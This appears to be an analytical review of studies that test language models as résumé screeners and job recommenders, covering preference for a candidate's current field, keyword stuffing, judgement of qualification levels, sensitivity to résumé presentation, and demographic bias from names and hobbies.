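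ChatGPT's scores are harder to judge. The bank manager's 61 may reflect experience of managing people, which is useful in HR, but the senior finance manager presumably has that experience too, and he got 24. Perhaps the model marked him down as overqualified. The recruiters scored each résumé only for its own job, so there is no human score to compare with ChatGPT's for either mismatched candidate.

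ω² can't show whether a model favours the current field too much, because it increases the more the model separates insiders from outsiders. A model that gave 90 to every matched résumé and 10 to every mismatched one would score a perfect 1, even though it would have rated the weak fraud candidate as highly as the strong finance one and rejected everyone who wanted to change field. Webster intended the test as a minimum standard, and it works well as one. It can identify a model that ignores relevant experience, but a model that gives too much weight to the current field would pass easily.

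The audit used one wording of the prompt and three résumés, none of them from the five test fields. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from the scores.

### Keyword stuffing

Webster next tried to find out why some models failed. He wrote résumés for two completely unqualified candidates, who had worked only in the service industry, and submitted both for the finance director's job. One résumé was well written and didn't mention finance. The other was full of financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital.

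Grok gave the plain résumé 15 and the stuffed one 92. The slower version of Mistral's Le Chat gave them 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores, and ChatGPT described the stuffed one as satirical or incoherent.

Grok's score of 15 shows that it could reject an unsuitable candidate when the résumé lacked the right words. It may have scored the HR, banking and finance résumés alike because all three use the vocabulary of office management. Nurses' and electricians' résumés share much less of that vocabulary, so the same model might sort these candidates firmly into their own fields. Reliance on keywords could therefore make a model ignore a candidate's current field in one comparison and favour it too much in another.

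Newer models may be harder to fool with keywords. GPT-5.2 rejected the keyword-stuffed résumé in Sood's RecruitBench. However, the benchmark's expected score for a career changer is too low for the job to appear on her list. Honest career changers may still miss out on jobs in a new field if their résumés use the vocabulary of their old one.

### Why fairness results need a test of competence

Webster's main argument is about audits that compare demographic groups. In another part of the study, he submitted the three résumés under 18 names, chosen to suggest Black, Hispanic and White men and women, and compared the scores with those of the nameless versions. For the finance and HR résumés, Grok's average scores were the same for every group as for the nameless version, which an ordinary fairness audit would have counted as an excellent result.

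But Grok also gave nearly the same score to candidates with and without relevant experience. A model that gives almost everyone 92 will treat men and women equally because it barely distinguishes between candidates. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". He argues that an audit should establish that a model can do the task before treating equal scores as evidence of fairness.

A competent model can still be unfair, and an audit that tests only for competence would miss this. The fast version of Gemini did not overrate the stuffed résumé, yet it scored the weak fraud candidate 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, whichever group the name suggested.

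The argument casts more doubt on good fairness results than on bad ones. If a model that is bad at judging experience also consistently gives women lower scores, the women still lose interviews, and an employer can't use the model's incompetence to excuse the gap.

A recommender that gives everyone the same ten popular jobs would seem not to favour candidates' current fields, but its advice would be useless. Masking the job titles wouldn't change the list, and the excess own-field share would be zero or negative for most candidates. A tester should therefore check that nurses and electricians get clearly different lists before measuring any preference for the current field.

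### Instructions that reward the same job

A preference for the current field doesn't have to come from the model's training. The people who write the prompt can ask for it, as a study from Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, shows. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had language models score about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Their sample prompt lists six criteria:

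1. Earlier roles should match the tasks of the job, with "extra weight to identical core responsibilities".
2. The candidate should have worked in the same or a related industry.
3. The résumé should state or clearly imply the required technical skills.
4. The candidate should have spent long enough in relevant roles, at the right seniority.
5. Past job titles and functions should resemble the new job.
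6. Degrees and certificates should meet the minimum requirements.

The first, second and fifth criteria reward doing the same kind of work as before, and the fourth counts years spent doing it. A sales representative who wants to become a data analyst and has taught herself the necessary software could do well on the third criterion and perhaps the sixth. But she would lose points on the other four, largely for the same lack of experience in analysis. A model that followed these instructions would favour candidates already in the field even if it had no such tendency of its own.

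Anzenberg and colleagues didn't compare the prompt with one that left out industry and titles, so its effect on the scores is unknown. They studied accuracy and demographic fairness. The language models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 when predicting which candidates had succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview or an offer. Eightfold's own model, Match Score, had an AUC of 0.85 and smaller gaps between racial groups. Anzenberg and colleagues all work for Eightfold, so they had an interest in that result, though this hardly affects what the prompt shows.

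Accuracy at predicting employers' decisions can hide a model's bias towards the candidate's current field. If employers tend to reject career changers, a prompt that leads the model to favour familiar job titles will make its predictions more accurate, even when some of the rejected candidates could have done the job.

A sample prompt in *ConFit v3* (2026), a study of résumé ranking, instead tells the model to check mandatory requirements stated in the advertisement, such as a degree, a physician's licence or technical skills, and says that candidates should rank lower the more of these they fail to meet. Under that rule, the salesperson who has learned data analysis isn't ranked lower for her old job title, while someone without a medical licence still ranks low for a doctor's job. A tester could run both prompts on the same résumés to measure how much of the preference comes from the instructions.

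The design of the software also affects how much it favours a candidate's current field. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examines one matching system that ignores dates and gaps in employment, and concludes that an unusual career gives a candidate more chances to match. The paper infers this from how the system works and does not test it on career changers. The conclusion applies best to people who have already worked in several fields, because someone who has only been a nurse has no experience in another field to match.

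### A pull towards AI jobs

Models can also steer candidates towards a field that has little to do with their résumés. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on careers, study, investments and start-ups. They used 25 prompts on each topic, and each answer was a ranked list of five suggestions. AI appeared in 61% of the career lists, and across all four topics it usually ranked first when it appeared.

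Trabelsi and colleagues call this result "prominence" rather than bias because there is no standard for how often AI should appear. AI work may be a good suggestion for many people. The prompts asked for general advice, so the 61% doesn't show how often a nurse or an electrician would be recommended an AI job after submitting a full résumé.

Their evidence on pay is firmer, because they could compare the models' estimates with official American wage records. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others.

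They then swapped the job titles in 495 matched pairs, leaving the occupation, place and other details unchanged. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.7% more. The models therefore overstated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027). This is the clearest evidence here that a job title alone can affect a model's output, though the titles belonged to vacancies, not candidates.

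A 10% error in estimated pay could change the order of the list if the recommender takes pay into account. Suppose two jobs pay $80,000 and suit a data analyst equally well, but only one has an AI title. If the model overestimates that job's pay by 10% and estimates the other's correctly, the AI job appears to pay $88,000 and ranks higher.

A pull toward AI jobs would affect the own-field share differently depending on the field. The American classification puts both data analysts and most AI developers under computer and mathematical occupations, so extra AI jobs would look like a preference for the analyst's current field. On a nurse's list, the same jobs would lower the own-field share and make the recommender seem more likely to suggest career changes. A tester should report which fields the other jobs come from. If nurses, electricians and political staffers all get AI jobs, the recommender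 is probably responding to the popularity of AI more than to their skills.

### When a list should stay in one field

A high own-field share can be right, most clearly in licensed work, where licence requirements can raise the share even if the recommender has no preference for the field. Suppose a search by skills alone finds ten jobs for a nurse. Five are healthcare jobs she is licensed to do, and five are outside healthcare. Of those outside healthcare, three need no licence and two, schoolteacher and social worker, need licences she lacks. Removing the two she can't legally take leaves five healthcare jobs out of eight, which raises her own-field share from 0.50 to 0.63.

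Licences can also lower the share. If the two forbidden jobs were midwife and paramedic, which are also in healthcare, removing them would reduce her share from 0.70 to 0.63. Because removing forbidden jobs can raise or lower the share, a tester should apply the licence check before calculating the reference share.

The nurse's licence gives her access to well-paid work that most people can't do, which is a good reason to rank nursing jobs highly. It doesn't justify leaving out the three jobs that need no licence, since having one doesn't make her worse at managing a clinic. Sales representatives and data analysts rarely need a licence, so a list of only jobs in their current field needs some other justification, such as higher pay or a better chance of an interview.

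A narrow list may hurt political staffers most. When a legislator loses an election, the whole office can be out of work at once, and many people with similar résumés then apply for the same few political jobs.

There is also some evidence that broader advice helps. *STEP* (2026), a study of career-path recommendation, cites randomised trials in which guiding job seekers towards suitable alternative occupations improved their outcomes. The alternatives have to be suitable, since a list of random jobs from other fields would also have a low own-field share but would help nobody.

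### What a stated wish to change field should do

No known study has measured how much a stated wish to leave a field changes the jobs a language model recommends. The closest evidence is from Malt, where some profiles stated a preference about working arrangements. Gemini took half a point off when a developer wanted remote work and the project was on site. A preference for part-time work had almost no effect, and Gemini's explanations treated working hours as negotiable.

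A recommender shouldn't treat a wish to leave nursing as negotiable in that way. But it could easily treat the wish as one weak signal among many, because it takes up a single line beside eight years of nursing duties. Eightfold's six criteria don't mention the candidate's wishes. That is understandable in a screener, where the person has already chosen to apply, but a job board that reused the prompt to recommend jobs would give the model no instruction to act on that line.

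The stated wish also helps to distinguish a recommender that clings to the current field from one that ignores it. With invented numbers, a nurse's results might look like this:

| Recommender | Compared with an electrician's list | Own-field share | Share after she asks to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the field | Nearly the same | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clings to the field | Completely different | 1.0 | 0.9 |
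| Uses the field sensibly | Mostly different | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The final share of nursing jobs needn't be zero, because jobs such as reviewing insurance claims may be classified as nursing. The tester should also look at the jobs that replace the nursing ones. If they are all entry-level or need licences she doesn't have, her wish has changed the recommendations, but they are of little use to her.

The test is more informative with a second variant that has the opposite line, "Seeking another job in my current field". A nurse's own-field share should rise towards 1 with this line and fall sharply with the original one. If it stays at 0.9 with both, the recommender isn't using her stated wishes.

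## Whether models judge qualification levels correctly

A recommender can pick the right field but the wrong level, offering helper jobs to a master electrician or director posts to a newly qualified nurse. No known study has measured the level gap (how far a recommended job is above or below the candidate's level) for language models in any of the five fields. Researchers have mostly tested résumé screeners instead, by checking whether a model prefers the better-qualified of two candidates.

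Testing whether a model judges qualifications correctly requires knowing which candidate is better qualified, and recruiters' ratings and past hiring decisions may be wrong about this. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using pairs of résumés written so that one candidate is better qualified.

### Résumé pairs with a known ranking

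For each job, Castleman and colleagues divide everything a résumé could mention into relevant attributes, *X*⁺, and irrelevant ones, *X*⁻. Skills, degrees and years of experience usually belong in the first set, names and unrelated hobbies in the second, and nothing belongs in both. If *f*(*c*) is the set of all candidate *c*'s attributes, then *f*(*c*) ∩ *X*⁺ is the set of her relevant ones. Two axioms state how a valid screener should treat candidates *c* and *c′*:

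- Strict preference: if *c* has all the relevant attributes of *c′* and at least one more, the screener should prefer *c*. In symbols, *f*(*c*) ∩ *X*⁺ ⊃ *f*(*c′*) ∩ *X*⁺ ⇒ *c* ≻ *c′*.
- Indifference: if both have the same relevant attributes, the screener should treat them as equals. In symbols, *f*(*c*) ∩ *X*⁺ = *f*(*c′*) ∩ *X*⁺ ⇒ *c* ∼ *c′*.

Suppose two nurses both have a licence and five years on a ward, and one also has a wound-care certificate that the job advertisement mentions. The screener should prefer her under the first axiom. If the only extra line on her résumé is instead about chess, the screener should prefer neither nurse under the second axiom.

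The researchers built their pairs in four steps:

1. They collected 186 advertisements for 25 job titles from the hiring platform Greenhouse, and had language models list the required and preferred qualifications in each.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote base résumés that met exactly the required qualifications.
3. To make a weaker candidate, the models removed *k* required qualifications, drawn at random. To make a stronger one, they added *k* preferred qualifications. The value of *k* was 1, 2 or 3.
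4. To make equal candidates, the models reworded a base résumé, and the researchers gave the copies names, awards or memberships that suggest different races and genders.

The screener received both résumés and the advertisement, and could answer "first", "second" or "abstain". Two formulas turn the answers into scores:

criterion validity = (1 / |*S*|) Σ 1[*P*(*c*⁺, *c*⁻) = *c*⁺]

discriminant validity = (1 / |*E*|) Σ 1[*P*(*c*ᴀ, *c*ʙ) = ⊥]

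*S* is the set of unequal pairs, each with a better candidate *c*⁺ and a weaker one *c*⁻, and *E* is the set of equal pairs. *P* is the model's answer, ⊥ means it declined to choose, and 1[ ] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. A model that picks the better candidate in 80 of 100 unequal pairs, declines in 15 and picks the weaker one in 5 has a criterion validity of 0.80. Neither criterion validity nor discriminant validity means much without the other, because a model that always declined would score 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

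### Nine models from 2024 and 2025

Castleman and colleagues tested nine models, all released in 2024 or 2025. The table gives criterion validity as a range, with the lower value from résumés that Claude wrote and the higher value from résumés that Gemini wrote. The last column gives the share of each model's errors in which it declined to choose.

| Model | One qualification of difference | Three qualifications | Errors that were refusals |
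|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91–0.95 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 93% |

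When résumés differed by three qualifications, five of the models scored 0.98 or 0.99. When they differed by only one, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.93. The smaller difference probably matters more in practice, because many applicants for a competitive job are nearly equally qualified.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from a coin flip, probably because it often declined to choose. If its usual mix of errors holds for these pairs, it picked the better candidate in about 44 of every 100, picked the weaker one in about 3, and declined in the rest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on the same pairs but picked the weaker candidate in roughly 23 of every 100. Llama 3.3 70B is therefore safer for applicants, provided that a person reviews the cases it declines. A job recommender has no such reviewer, so if it can't tell two qualification levels apart, the assistant and the supervisor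 get the same list.

Average criterion validity varied slightly with the kind of qualification. It was 0.85 when the difference was a degree and 0.81 when it was a soft skill such as curiosity. The average fell to 0.66 when the change appeared only in the summary at the top of the résumé, though there were just 28 such pairs.

Some of the errors may come from faults in the candidate pairs. In one example, the stronger candidate had a computer-science degree from Harvard and the weaker one listed no education, yet seven of eight models declined to choose. The qualification was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so if the weaker candidate's work history counts as equivalent, the two were equally qualified and those seven models were right not to choose.

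The wording of the prompt could also matter. When the researchers rewrote it by hand without changing its meaning, average criterion validity fell by 0.06, and Gemma 3 12B's validity on the software jobs fell from 0.96 to 0.69.

### Nurses, turbine technicians and sales

Most job advertisements on Greenhouse are for technology companies, so Castleman and colleagues collected ten more for each of three other jobs, including nurse practitioner, from LinkedIn and Indeed. They also took real résumés from a Reddit forum, filled in any missing required qualifications, and then added or removed others as before. The scores below are averaged over differences of one, two and three qualifications.

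| Model | Criterion: software | Criterion: nurse practitioner | Criterion: real software résumés | Discriminant: software | Discriminant: nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
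| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Criterion validity was lower for nurse practitioners than for software engineers in seven of the nine models, by an average of 0.06 across all nine. This gap is the closest thing to a measured occupational bias in judging qualification levels, but it is small and based on ten advertisements. The models may be worse at interpreting clinical qualifications, or the nursing advertisements may list vaguer ones. On the real software résumés, criterion validity dropped by 0.09 on average, mostly because the models made no choice more often. Real résumés contain more information irrelevant to the job, which makes a single added skill easier to miss.

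Wind turbine technician is the tested job closest to the skilled trades. When candidates differed by one qualification, the models generally did worse on technicians than on software engineers, but when they differed by three, the models did almost as well on both. When a man and a woman had the same qualifications, GPT-5 declined to choose between them in every software pair, 82% of nurse-practitioner pairs and 66% of turbine pairs. It showed no gender bias, since it chose men and women equally often in all three jobs, but it still made an arbitrary choice in a third of the technician pairs.

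Ten of the 25 Greenhouse job titles are in sales, and one qualification added for a field sales representative was familiarity with grocery shops. Castleman and colleagues do not report criterion validity separately for sales. They discuss one sales role individually, a German-speaking business development representative, but only to compare demographic groups. When the models had to choose between equal candidates, most tended to pick White men least often, but for this role the differences were smaller or reversed. The Greenhouse set also includes data scientists and data engineers, again without separate scores, but no jobs in politics.

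### Tests of newer models

The strongest models in that study are more than a year old, and researchers have mostly tested newer ones differently. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 1,759 pairs of résumés and job descriptions from a public dataset that labels each pair as a fit or not. The models rated each candidate on seven criteria, including seniority, and a formula combined the ratings into a score.

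GPT-6 Luna had an AUC of 0.647 and GPT-6.1 Sol had 0.636, close to GPT-5.2's 0.62 on Sood's interview data. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fitting candidates accepted and the share of unfitting candidates rejected, was 0.610 and 0.589 respectively. Guessing would give 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 54% of the candidates the dataset labels as a fit, partly because the cut-off that worked best on the practice data was strict.

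GPT-5 picked the better candidate 98% or 99% of the time when three qualifications separated the two. GPT-6 is unlikely to be so much worse, so its lower score probably reflects a difference between the tasks. Real pairs mix many small strengths and weaknesses, and some of the labels may be wrong. A much cheaper program that returns probabilities and writes no text scored 0.632 on the same data, nearly the same as GPT-6. Because the two systems are so different, their similar scores suggest that the labels may be limiting both.

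Ul Haq and colleagues also scored each of 572 unchanged résumés seven times. The typical spread for one résumé was 1.4 points out of 100 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 4.1 with GPT-6 Luna. If an extra qualification raises a score by only a point or two, scoring the résumés again could reverse the order of two candidates.

*EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese test of twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had balanced accuracies of 66% to 71% when judging whether a candidate fitted a job. They scored between 85 and 97 out of 100 on a recommender's task, ranking about eight jobs for one résumé. However, each set of jobs had only one right answer, which the researchers had constructed, so a model could do well by recognising the candidate's occupation without judging her qualification level. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning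 where they could, which may have lowered the scores.

### Modest and boastful résumés

All these tests assume that the résumé describes the candidate accurately. Real candidates undersell and oversell themselves, and a model that treats their résumés as accurate will misjudge them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Cohen, Shani and colleagues (2025) had language models write three résumés for the same candidate, one factual, one understating her achievements and one inflating them. They mixed these with real résumés and tested whether models could classify them all as junior, mid-level or senior.

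| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, without extra training | 78.6% |
| Word counts and a simple statistical model | 81.2% |
| DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the task | 87.2% |
| RoBERTa, a larger one trained on the task | 90.6% |

GPT-4 did slightly worse than counting words. It is now very old, and newer models would probably do better, but the result shows that a model's fluent comments about a career don't guarantee that it has judged the career's level correctly. RoBERTa's lead may overstate its ability, because the same kind of prompt produced the inflated résumés in both its training and test data. It could have learned to recognise phrases that such prompts tend to produce.

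Cohen and colleagues' sample prompt for the boastful version asks for inflated job titles and longer periods in important roles, and the one for the modest version asks for humbler titles and leaves out major achievements. They nevertheless describe the facts as identical across the three versions. No reader could recover the truth from a résumé with false dates. They report how often each language model confused junior, mid-level and senior résumés, but not separately for each version, so it is impossible to tell whether GPT-4 overrated the boastful candidates, underrated the modest ones, or mostly erred on ordinary résumés. The difference matters for a recommender because an overrated candidate wastes time on jobs she won't get, while an underrated one may never learn that better jobs were open to her.

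A second experiment, in Chen and Xiao's *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), kept the facts fixed more strictly. Chen and Xiao invented six candidates for each of 17 O\*NET occupations: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They then rewrote every résumé in four ways, by adding padding, turning bullet points into paragraphs, polishing the prose as an AI assistant might, and imitating the jumbled text that results when software reads a badly laid-out file. A program rejected any version that lost a fact or gained a skill.

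In the main results, six small open models gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 55% to 78% of pairs. Changing only the presentation altered 29% to 46% of the models' decisions about who was better. About a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates of the same level, where a change does less harm, but in many of the others a tidier or messier file changed the ranking of candidates at different levels. These models date from about 2024, and the best of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was among the weakest that Castleman and colleagues tested. Whether current models are more consistent is an open question.

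### When the job description is short

A candidate's qualification level depends on the job, so the advertisement matters as much as the résumé. In Varshney and Ganuthula's *Signal or Noise?* (2025), Claude, GPT, Gemini and three recruiters scored ten different résumés for a product manager's job, first with a full description and then with one cut down to the title, a basic outline and the core requirements.

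| Scorer | Average with full description | Average with short description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.6 | 65.6 |
| Gemini | 65.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT | 64.3 | 82.9 |

GPT's average rose by almost 19 points, while the recruiters kept their scores about the same or lowered them slightly. Part of the rise may be reasonable, because a shorter list of requirements gives fewer reasons to mark a candidate down. The recruiters seem to have inferred the missing requirements from their experience of what such jobs involve.

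A screener that raises everyone's score for a vaguely advertised job does little harm, since the order of the candidates needn't change. A recommender that did the same would move vague advertisements up the list. Suppose a data analyst scores 64 for a well-described job and 83 for a similar one whose advertisement says almost nothing. The vague job would come first, and if its unstated requirements are well above her level, the list will overstate how qualified she is for it.

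The study is too small to establish that short descriptions are the cause. The paper doesn't name the versions of the models, and one recruiter gave every candidate zero in some of the later rounds. GPT's average score for ten copies of a single résumé also rose from 50.5 with the job description alone to 76.1 when the researchers added a profile of a multinational company. Its scores may simply shift with any change to the prompt.

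There is even less evidence from recommenders themselves. *JobRecoGPT* (2023), an early experiment with invented candidates, notes that the language model's recommendations overlooked mismatches in candidates' proficiency. *JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a job-search system that found 92% of the relevant jobs for junior searches and all of them for mid-level searches, but only 23% for senior ones. If this pattern is common, senior candidates would miss suitable jobs before any language model assessed them. The low senior figure could also mean that those searches had more relevant jobs than the results page could hold.

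### Signs of level in the five fields

Office careers have a fairly standard ladder of titles, and software tends to assume that everyone is on it. When Nghiem and colleagues had a model match job titles, their prompt ranked seniority from executive, vice-president, director and manager down to junior, associate and assistant. That suits a data analyst who becomes a senior analyst and then a manager. It fits the other fields less well:

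- In the skilled trades, level often depends on a licence grade. An electrician typically moves from apprentice to journeyman to master, and none of these words appears on the ladder. The grades and their requirements also differ between states.
- A sales title can mislead in the other direction. An account executive is usually an ordinary salesperson, although "executive" is the ladder's top rung. Results against quota say more, but 120% of a small target may be worth less than 90% of a large one, and résumés rarely state the target.
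- In politics, a member of a village council and a member of a national parliament have both won elected office, but the size of the electorate, the budget and the staff separate them. A legislative assistant in the US Congress usually outranks a legislative correspondent, yet the ladder puts assistants at the bottom.
- Nurses have clearer signs of level, such as licences and specialist certificates, but a charge nurse and a staff nurse may hold the same licence.

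Researchers usually avoid these problems by measuring level in years of experience. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes welders as having one to eight years of experience with each of two welding methods. A model can compare these numbers without understanding welding. No known study has tested whether models read licence grades, quotas or elected offices correctly, so it is a plausible guess that they misjudge electricians more than analysts.

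Models may also infer qualification level from details that weren't meant to indicate it. In an experiment with freelancers by Hoffmann and colleagues, Gemini took off 0.3 to 0.6 points when a person's daily rate was above or below the client's target, and its explanations treated a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience. A model could therefore mistake a tradeswoman who charges little because she works in a poor area for a beginner.

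### Candidates who don't differ by neat addition

Real candidates rarely differ the way these test pairs do. One nurse may have three more years on the ward, while another has managed a budget. The strict-preference axiom doesn't apply when each candidate has something the other lacks, so a model could satisfy it every time and still judge most real shortlists badly. Castleman and colleagues describe the axioms as "necessary but not sufficient" and advise reading their scores as optimistic compared with real hiring.

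Given that reply, the test is more useful for catching bad models than for approving good ones. A model that doesn't rate a candidate higher for an extra qualification when everything else is equal is unlikely to weigh that qualification well against other strengths. But GPT-5's score of 0.99 doesn't show that it would judge the two nurses correctly, and the much lower scores of GPT-6 models on labelled pairs suggest that real candidates are much harder to compare than résumés that differ only by an added qualification.

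The axioms also treat all relevant qualifications as equally important. In a nursing job, a missing licence rules the candidate out, while a missing line about teamwork hardly matters, yet the axioms count each as a difference of one qualification. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a way to test this assumption. The researchers take one base résumé per job, remove every combination of three required qualifications, add every combination of three preferred ones, and estimate the effect of each qualification on a model's score. They then test whether the three effects are equal. The same design shows whether removing two qualifications together lowers the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

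Overqualification is a more basic challenge because it means that more qualifications are not always better. An employer may reasonably worry that a former sales director will soon leave a junior sales job. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to check whether each candidate is overqualified or underqualified, which could lead the model to break the strict-preference axiom by design. Castleman and colleagues largely avoid this conflict because they add only qualifications that the advertisement lists as preferred.

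The conflict mostly disappears for a recommender, because it should replace jobs a candidate is overqualified for with better ones. Adding a qualification should therefore never lower the overall level of the list. A tester can add a master's licence to an electrician's résumé and check that the new list contains more supervisory jobs and fewer helper jobs. An unchanged list would be like a screener refusing to choose between two candidates, and a list of lower-level jobs would be like a screener picking the weaker one.

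## Whether hobbies and other irrelevant sections change the result

Adding a master's licence to an electrician's résumé should change the jobs recommended to her, but adding "chess" probably shouldn't, though people disagree about where to draw the line. No known study has added ordinary hobbies to résumés from the five test fields and compared the recommended jobs. Researchers have instead varied the clubs, volunteering, writing style and party support on résumés, mostly to test résumé screeners.

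### What counts as irrelevant

Hobbies are irrelevant to most jobs, but they can reveal a lot about an applicant's background. The test CVs in *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) use hobbies as signs of social class, with rowing and squash for well-off Americans and bingo and television for poorer ones. Hobbies can also reveal gender. Anzenberg and colleagues describe an Amazon tool, reported in 2018, that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

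However, many of these lines describe unpaid work, which can be relevant to a job. Bertrand and Mullainathan included volunteering among the details they used to strengthen their higher-quality résumés. In politics, there is almost no distinction between paid and unpaid work, because a campaign volunteer may do the same work as a paid organiser. A legislative aide's best evidence that she can manage people may be that she once recruited and scheduled 40 volunteers.

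Relevance also depends on the job. The 40 volunteers matter for a campaign manager's job, perhaps for a sales manager's, and hardly at all for a data analyst's. A screener assesses résumés for one job, so a tester can decide in advance which lines should count. A recommender ranks many jobs at once, and a hobby may justify moving one of them up the list. It is reasonable for "chess" to add a job teaching chess, but probably not for it to replace sales jobs with analyst jobs.

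The prompt's instructions can also determine whether a model considers hobbies. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring prompt that includes cultural fit and personal traits, which a model can hardly assess without considering hobbies.

There is little evidence here on how human recruiters use such sections. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, showed six HR professionals pairs of summaries of the same résumé. In some pairs, one summary covered only work experience and the other covered the whole résumé. Four modestly preferred the work-only summary, and two had no clear preference. Six people are too few to represent recruiters in general, and the four may have liked a focused summary without objecting to hobbies.

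Some applicants think these sections matter. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites earlier research in which minority applicants tried to avoid discrimination by removing or rewording memberships that revealed their background.

### Names, clubs and line breaks

Seshadri and colleagues' main experiment tested two steps of a hiring system: ranking résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement, and summarising them. They used 525 résumés written by a language model and 1,175 from a public collection, with 154 LinkedIn advertisements. They then made several kinds of change:

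- They gave each résumé a first name typical of Black or White women or men.
- In the model-written résumés, they also had a language model add awards, mentoring and clubs to suit that identity. A product manager called Latoya mentored for Black Girls Code, while Heather, with the same career, co-founded a Tech Ladies Club.
- As neutral changes, they swapped a name for another from the same group, introduced ten typing errors, or replaced the line breaks with spaces.

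The ranking measure is exclusion, the share of résumés in the top group that drop out of it after the change. If two of the top five résumés fall below fifth place, exclusion is 40%. The table shows average exclusion across four embedding models for top groups of different sizes.

| Change | Model-written résumés | Résumés from the public collection |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the other gender | 31.8% | 25.5% |
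| Name of the other race | 31.7% | 25.4% |
| Spaces instead of line breaks | 28.0% | 15.4% |

The last row of the table shows that removing line breaks excluded almost as many of the model-written résumés as changing the candidate's race did. For one model, mistral-embed, it pushed out 73% of the top five. Without this row, the table would look like strong evidence of discrimination. Replacing one White woman's name with another White woman's name also had about as much effect as changing the gender or race. Most of the reaction to names therefore seems to come from a general tendency to react to any edit, not from a specific prejudice.

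A candidate who is wrongly excluded loses the same chance whether the model is fragile or biased, but the remedies differ. Standardising the layout of every résumé could reduce the harm from fragility, but it would not correct a model that consistently ranks Black candidates lower.

The effect of the clubs and awards is harder to explain as fragility. When Seshadri and colleagues changed them along with the name, exclusion rose by a further 16.4 percentage points for changes from White to Black, but by only 2.9 points for changes from Black to White. A model that merely reacted to edits should react about equally in both directions. Race itself may still not be the cause, since the text about Black organisations may have had less in common with the advertisements. Swapping one set of White women's clubs for another would have helped to separate these explanations, but the neutral changes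 didn't include such a swap.

The summaries, written by six language models, varied less. The researchers compared features such as length, readability and how positive the wording was. Differences between racial groups were statistically significant in up to 20% of tests, compared with at most 3% for gender. The researchers made no neutral changes here, but fragility is a less likely explanation because random reactions to individual names should mostly average out over hundreds of résumés.

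Line breaks and clubs in a résumé could also affect which postings a recommender retrieves, though perhaps less than the table suggests. An edit that changes every posting's score by the same amount doesn't change the list.

### What clubs and hobbies reveal

Removing names doesn't stop a model from inferring a candidate's gender and ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a gender and an ethnic group. For example, they used chess and building computers as hobbies for men and baking for women. From these lines alone, the models they tested identified gender and ethnicity with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

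Eighteen models compared or scored the candidates. They tended to favour résumés with lines associated with Chinese and White men, although every version had the same qualifications. Asking for a short explanation before the decision didn't reliably narrow these gaps, and it widened them for some models.

Languages were the main clue to ethnicity, and hobbies and activities were the main clues to gender. The gaps between ethnic groups were wider than those between men and women, so the language line probably did more harm than the hobbies. If a salesperson's recommended jobs change when she adds "chess", the recommender may be more likely to treat her as a man, even if the tester meant chess as a neutral hobby. Comparing several hobbies with different gender associations would help to test this.

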